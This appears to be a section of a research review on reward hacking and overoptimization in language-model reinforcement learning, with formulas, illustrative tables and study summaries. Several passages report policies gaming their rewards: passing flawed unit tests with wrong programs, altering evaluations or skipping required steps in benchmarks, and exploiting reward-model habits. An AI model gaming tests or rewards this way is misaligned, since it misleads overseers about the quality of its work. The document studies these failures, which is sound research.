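A better algorithm can make an optimizer stronger without changing the policy's size. Yao and colleagues compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, which differ in how they turn rewards into updates. They used an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted a point for anything else. At 2 billion parameters, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. RLOO's hacking rate was 67–68% across three model sizes, compared with 48–53% for GRPO,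 which is consistent with the weakness explanation. DAPO fits less neatly, because its hacking rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion.

Search procedures differ in more than speed. Two procedures can reach the same proxy reward through different kinds of response, so a procedure can have its own prior.

Suppose a response has gold reward a and proxy reward a + 3b, where b is a feature that doesn't affect quality. Among ordinary responses, a and b vary independently and normally, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Picking random samples with high proxy reward mostly selects for high a, because b hardly varies. By the rule for normal distributions given earlier, 1/1.09, or 92%, of the gain in proxy reward is real. Gradient ascent instead changes a response in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. For every unit it adds to a, it adds 3 units to b, which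 raises the proxy by another 9. Only 10% of the gain is real, because gradient ascent ignores how rare large values of b are.

Two researchers tested for such a difference with small neural networks. They trained one network on random data and treated its output as the true value of a point with ten coordinates. They then trained a proxy network of the same design on the true values of 50 points. They drew a million random points and took 50 gradient steps from each to raise its proxy value. When they compared random and gradient-optimized points with nearly the same proxy value, the gradient-optimized points generally had lower true values, averaged over ten repetitions.

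They also tried picking the best of 100 random points, and found the same true values as for ordinary random points with equal proxy values. This is expected because choosing from more points makes high proxy values more common but doesn't change what a point with a given proxy value is like. Comparing points with equal proxy values therefore separates the effect of where a procedure searches from the effect of how much it searches.

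In another version, the researchers trained the proxy to match the true function's slopes at the sampled points instead of its values. Gradient search then found better points than random selection at the same proxy value, reversing the earlier result. Gradient search therefore does badly when the proxy's slopes are wrong, rather than being inherently worse. Training on values alone leaves those slopes poorly determined.

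This experiment differs greatly from language-model training. The networks were tiny, and the gradient steps changed the points directly, whereas reinforcement learning changes a policy's parameters, so every response still comes from a policy that began with pretraining. The closest equivalent for language models is Gao and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, of best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal proxy reward. Neither method was consistently better.

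### Policies that learn what the scorer accepts

An optimizer might also become stronger by learning how the scorer works, so that it searches less blindly. Beigi, Jin and Huang studied this in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), using a 14-billion-parameter model trained to solve programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of an incomplete set of tests that a program passed, and the testing software had three weaknesses that let wrong programs pass. The gold reward came from a complete set. The policy was given only the problem, so it had to discover the weaknesses through training.

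The average gold reward peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the average proxy reward rose to 0.86. By the end, about 65% of the policy's programs did well on the proxy tests but failed almost all of the complete ones.

During training, the researchers repeatedly showed the policy the same set of programs and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how a wrong program might pass. Two other models graded its replies. Its ability to judge correctness passed a fixed threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict the tests' verdict at step 47, and its ability to identify exploitable weaknesses at step 103. Frequent exploitation began only at about step 164.

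These abilities seem to be part of the cause. When Beigi and colleagues suppressed the internal activity patterns associated with them, the exploitation rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without the tests barely changed. The intervention also made more programs fail the proxy tests outright, so it affected more than exploitation.

When the researchers fixed two of the three weaknesses in the tests, the policy shifted to exploiting the third. When they instead trained it on the gold reward, the exploitation rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the policy could still identify exploitable weaknesses about as well as before. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed reward, and frequent exploitation returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. How soon a policy frequently exploits an objective therefore depends on both the objective and what the policy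 has already learned about the scorer.

Pretraining probably made this easier, since a model trained on large amounts of code has seen how testing software works. This knowledge is also part of the model's prior, and it can lead to exploits as well as honest solutions. Beigi and colleagues say they began the study after noticing that larger models trained on flawed rewards reasoned explicitly about the reward. That observation is a reason not to assume that larger policies will always be as harmless as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. But a policy may find the weaknesses of a learned reward model much harder to identify by reasoning than those of testing software, which are specific and easy to describe.

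### Exploitation across model generations

Comparisons between generations of released models show how exploitation changes when developers improve everything at once. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks with files and software tools. Each task had a legitimate solution but also allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a required step or altering the evaluation.

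Among OpenAI's models, the share of runs with such shortcuts rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 6.8% for o1 and 11.8% for o3. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 0.6% for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Much else changed between these generations. Thaman classes o1 and o3 as models that reason at length before answering and whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning. For GPT-4o and the Claude 4.5 models, he describes reinforcement learning as one part of broader training for safety and helpfulness. Each model also learned from its own developer's rewards, so these comparisons do not hold the objective fixed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, does not infer a general effect of scale from such rates because training, prompting, architecture and tasks also vary.

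Two DeepSeek models allow a closer comparison because they have the same architecture and pretraining, so neither size nor pretraining can explain a difference between them. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9%. This difference is consistent with the weakness explanation, but Thaman cautions that the models' entire post-training differed, so more optimization may not be the only cause. For instance, the example answers could have taught DeepSeek-V3 to follow instructions more carefully.

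Exploitation also depends on task difficulty, which complicates these trends. When Thaman made the honest solutions harder but left the same shortcuts available, every model's exploitation rate rose. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.2%, and o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also reports that exploitation increased with difficulty for most of five newer models. A more capable model might therefore exploit a fixed benchmark less because it finds the honest solution easier. But its users are likely to give it harder work, on which the rate could be higher.

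### Which kind of strength matters

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists published evidence that reward hacking gets worse with scale, that it lessens with scale, and that it hardly depends on scale. These results need not conflict, because the experiments strengthened different things.

The effect of more optimization is the best tested. With the policy and the objective held fixed, gold reward has often risen and then fallen with longer training or more sampling, as the weakness explanation predicts. The results for policy size depend on the kind of model. Larger networks without pretraining often did worse than smaller ones when trained on the same flawed reward, while larger pretrained models generally did no worse, and sometimes better. For pretrained models, parameter count is a poor measure of how strongly a policy optimizes.

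The ability to reason about the scorer has been tested least. Beigi and colleagues studied it only in programming tasks with three known weaknesses. A more informative experiment would train policies that differ in this ability against learned reward models of several sizes, then compare them after equal amounts of training. If the larger reward models kept their advantage against the policies that reason best about the scorer, the case for the good-priors explanation would be much stronger.

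## Does the widening gap support the weakness forecast?

The widening proxy–gold gap seems to support the weakness explanation's forecast directly:

1. At every reward-model size tested, the gap widens as optimization distance grows.
2. Future optimizers will move policies further from their starting points.
3. Objectives that give good results now will therefore stop doing so.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* comes close to this argument when it calls the eventual fall in quality a "structural guarantee". Experiments support the first premise well, but the conclusion also requires that a wide gap means gold reward is falling and that reward models will not improve fast enough to keep up.

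### What the gap formula implies

Gao and colleagues fitted gold reward in best-of-n with d(α − βd), and proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d. If proxy reward is ad, the gap is

G(d) = ad − d(α − βd) = d(a − α + βd)

and its slope is a − α + 2βd. The gap therefore widens at every distance as long as β is positive and a is at least as large as α. If proxy reward is instead d(a − bd), to allow for its slight downward bend, the gap becomes d(a − α + (β − b)d). It still widens, because b was much smaller than β.

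At the turning point, d = α/2β, the gap grows as fast as proxy reward, with slope a. Before that point it grows more slowly, because part of each proxy gain is real. We therefore can't tell from widening alone which side of the turning point a policy is on.

The table uses illustrative values, a = 1.2 and α = 1. The lower β represents a larger reward model.

| Distance (d) | Gap when β = 0.20 | Gap when β = 0.15 |
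|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.20 |

The gap widens with distance for both reward models, as the weakness explanation predicts. It widens more slowly for the larger model, as the prior explanation predicts, although that model's greater accuracy could also be the cause. The two findings are compatible because the first involves a change in the optimizer and the second a change in the reward model.

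A wide gap is also an unreliable sign of danger. In this example, the gap at the turning point is 1.75 for the smaller reward model and 2.33 for the larger one. The gap is wider with the larger model because the policy has moved further from its starting point, and the policy has also gained more gold reward by then.

### How strongly a widening gap favours either explanation

The widening gap does little to support the weakness forecast, because it is almost certain under both explanations. It would be expected if optimizers have merely been too weak to find a proxy's flaws, but also if they have had a good prior, which makes errors rarer without removing them all. Selection for high scores then favours whatever errors remain. The exception is the ideal reward model described earlier, whose average gap is zero at any distance, but no real reward model is likely to match it.

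Suppose a widening gap is 99% likely under the weakness explanation and 95% likely under the prior explanation. Someone who began with even odds should then raise their confidence in the weakness explanation only from 50% to 51%.

The turning point is more informative than the gap because the two explanations differ on how soon it comes. If a turning point within the range of ordinary training has a probability of 80% under the weakness explanation and 40% under the prior explanation, seeing one should move the same person from 50% to 67% confidence in the weakness explanation. These probabilities are invented, but the turning point is the better evidence as long as the two explanations differ more about it than about the gap.

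### The turning point against the applied distance

The forecast depends on how quickly D, the distance over which developers optimize their policies, grows relative to d*, the turning point of the reward models they use. If both are growing, D eventually overtakes d* only if D grows faster.

For best-of-n with a fixed α, d* is α/2β, so it rises as β falls. Suppose each tenfold increase in reward-model size lowers β by c, and each generation of reward models is g tenfold steps larger than the last. For small changes, the turning point keeps its lead in proportion if

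ΔD/D < cg/β

where ΔD is the increase in applied distance per generation. In the next table, α = 1, β starts at 0.20 and falls by 0.02 per generation, and developers start with best-of-100. Both the starting values and the trend are illustrative.

| Generation | Turning point | D if n grows 10-fold each time | D if n grows 100-fold each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 2.78 | 2.43 | 2.87 |
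| 2 | 3.13 | 2.87 | 3.58 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 3.24 | 4.17 |

With tenfold growth in samples, better reward models stay ahead. With hundredfold growth, the optimizer overtakes them in the first generation.

Even then, the objective has hardly failed. In the last column, gold reward rises from 1.18 to 1.74 over the three generations and ends within 3% of the best that reward model could give. By the fitted formulas, average gold reward drops below its starting level only past twice the turning point in best-of-n, and past e (about 2.7) times the turning point in reinforcement learning. An average can still hide rare and serious failures.

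It is harder to scale reward models fast enough for reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, doubling the number of training steps roughly doubles d. With α = 1 and β = 0.50, the turning point is at d = 2.7, and β must fall to 0.37 to double it. If each tenfold increase in reward-model size lowered β by 0.05, that would take a reward model nearly 400 times as large.

Extra comparisons look even less able to keep pace. Doubling d when the KL is 10 nats raises the KL to 40 nats, which would take about 10 trillion times as many comparisons under the logarithmic rule of Aouad and colleagues. This overstates the difficulty for reinforcement learning, where some of the KL has no effect on reward.

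### How far current training goes

The second premise, that future optimizers will go further, has some support. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computation used to train language models, and in some cases matches or exceeds pretraining. It attributes the growth partly to a shift from learned reward models to rewards that a program can check, such as unit tests. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for mathematical reasoning, removed the KL penalty because reasoning models can move far from their starting points, and replaced the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer. The longest training runs may therefore provide little evidence about how learned reward models hold up.

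Some developers keep the penalty but allow the total distance to grow. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaced the penalty's reference policy with a recent version of the policy being trained, so the penalty limited only how far the policy had moved since the last replacement.

Leading companies rarely publish the total KL of their training, and the figures that are published are hard to compare. OpenAI's earlier figure for summarization was around 10 nats. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) plots results for small policies from 50 to beyond 200 nats, or d from 7 to over 14. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), KL rose from 0.013 to 0.084 during a successful run on school mathematics problems. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves that the KL of a whole response is the sum of the expected KL at each token, so if 0.084 is an average per token, the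 total for a 500-token answer would be 42 nats, or d = 6.5. If 0.084 already covers the whole answer, d is only 0.3.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that developers should watch the total KL divergence. In its experiments with a simulated teacher, KL budgets of 10 and 20 for a whole conversation were enough to make the teacher's behaviour worse and much simpler. Spreading the same budget over a longer conversation did not make empty replies less frequent, so a small KL per token is weak evidence that behaviour has not degraded.

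However, better optimizers will not necessarily move a policy further from its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a policy's own responses tends to find one close to the starting policy in KL, while training on fixed examples can end up arbitrarily far away. If improved algorithms find shorter routes to the same reward, D could grow much more slowly than the compute used. This applies best to tasks with a definite solution, because a policy can nearly always get a slightly higher score from a learned reward model by moving further.

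Developers can also choose to stop early. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a language model that Meta built for social chat. The reward model scored the twelfth version's answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from users, but in only 43.7% on internal prompts. In a week-long trial, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team then kept the share of comparisons that each new version won under the reward model below 65%, and engagement rose again in the next three versions. As the weakness explanation holds, the reward model worked here because developers limited the optimization against it. But the forecast requires developers to relax that limit, and Meta's team tightened it.

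### Why the size trend cannot simply be extended

β cannot keep falling steadily as reward models grow, because it would eventually reach zero. In the illustrative example above, it would fall from 0.20 to zero after ten tenfold increases in reward-model size. Gold reward would then have no turning point, which would settle the question in favour of the prior explanation. At still larger sizes, gold reward would grow faster than in proportion to d and eventually exceed the limit proved by Mroueh.

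Gao and colleagues tested proxies from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, a range of only three tenfold steps. Over that range, a β that starts at 0.20 would reach 0.14 if it fell by 0.02 per step and 0.146 if it fell by 10% per step, a difference that noisy measurements could hardly detect. After ten steps, the fixed decline would leave no turning point, while the 10% decline would put it at d = 7.2. β might also level off at 0.13, which would hold the turning point at d = 3.8 however large the reward model became, and any steady growth in D would eventually exceed that.

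The earlier table depends on the same assumption. If its trends continued, the turning point would move back ahead of hundredfold growth in samples by the sixth generation, but only because β was approaching zero.

Every proxy in the experiment was also smaller than the gold model, so the trend covers proxies approaching the gold model but none larger than it. If the labels came from humans instead, even a proxy that learned them perfectly would reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

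The turning point also depends on more than reward-model size. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests a method that steers the policy away from responses unlike those the reward model learned from. The method avoided overoptimization at larger KL distances than an ordinary KL penalty did. Ackermann and colleagues instead discourage the policy from settling where small changes in its parameters alter the reward sharply. This worked better than a KL penalty in most of their experiments with language models. Improvements like these can help preserve the turning point's lead without a larger reward model.

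More capable policies could move the turning point, d*, the other way. Gao and colleagues warn that policies might learn to manipulate reward models deliberately. If they do, d* will depend on the policy's abilities as well as the reward model's size, so it could shrink even as reward models grow. Gao and colleagues suggest that this change might be abrupt.

### Retraining the reward model

The forecast also assumes that the objective stays fixed while the optimizer improves. Developers can instead collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model, as the Anthropic researchers did about once a week. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. One round covers d/k and gains

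(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

The k rounds together gain

d(α − β log d + β log k)

so retraining adds βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.50, training to d = 6 yields a gold reward of 0.62 in one round, 2.70 in two and 4.78 in four. Setting the slope to zero shows that the turning point becomes k·exp(α/β − 1), which is k times as far away. Developers could then keep up with a growing D simply by adding rounds in proportion.

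This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be summed across rounds. It must fail for very short rounds, because otherwise retraining often enough would produce unlimited gains. Retraining leaves α unchanged, so by this account it doesn't reduce selection for noise.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of reward-model and policy training, using a policy with 410 million parameters, proxies with 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. The best approach was to train each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restart the policy from its original state. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. After one round, gold reward became negative beyond about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive. Improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every variant.

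Shrinking improvements are consistent with the formula. At a fixed total distance d, the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. But the best approach doesn't really test the formula, because it restarts the policy and so distances don't add up across rounds. The variant that continued from the previous round's policy is a closer match, and it did badly. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its answers. The formula also allows for such a failure, since more rounds help only if each one stops before about 2.7 times the distance at its turning point. A round that goes further leaves gold reward lower than it started, and repeating it lowers gold reward again.

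After retraining, the 160-million-parameter proxy reward models still did better than the 70-million-parameter ones, especially when Wolf and colleagues combined the models from all the rounds. Reward-model scale and retraining therefore seem to work together.

Baldo and colleagues found less benefit from retraining the reward model. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for clinical counselling against a reward model built on psychologists' judgments. The policy's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while its score from the reward model kept rising. About 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay". The researchers then added about 15,000 comparisons targeting the habits the policy had exploited to the original 30,000, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. A policy trained against it also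 improved and then declined, and most of its exploits were new.

This is a harder case for the formula, but it doesn't fully test retraining. Baldo and colleagues chose the preferred response in each new pair using the original reward model's scores and an automatic check for known exploits. The new comparisons therefore corrected those flaws but added no new human judgment about anything else.

More frequent correction worked better. Every five training steps, another language model looked for habits that the original reward model seemed to score highly and could add a penalty for one of them. With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The pattern was similar when a different model scored the benchmark.

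New comparisons can also make a reward model temporarily worse, which contradicts the assumption that α and β are constant. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example from a small simulated garden, where an agent is supposed to water every tomato. After 1,800 comparisons, the retrained reward function rewarded the agent for entering any square with a tomato, so the agent stayed on one square. The agent's true performance fell after some rounds and recovered after others.

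Meta's chat models provide the longest record of retraining, and the gains show no clear decline. Nie and colleagues refreshed the data and reward models between versions, and seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The fourteenth version brought the largest increase in the share of people using the product, 8.8%. Much else changed between versions, so retraining may not account for all of the gains. Engagement is also only a proxy for what is good for users, and retraining on engagement cannot correct the difference between the two.
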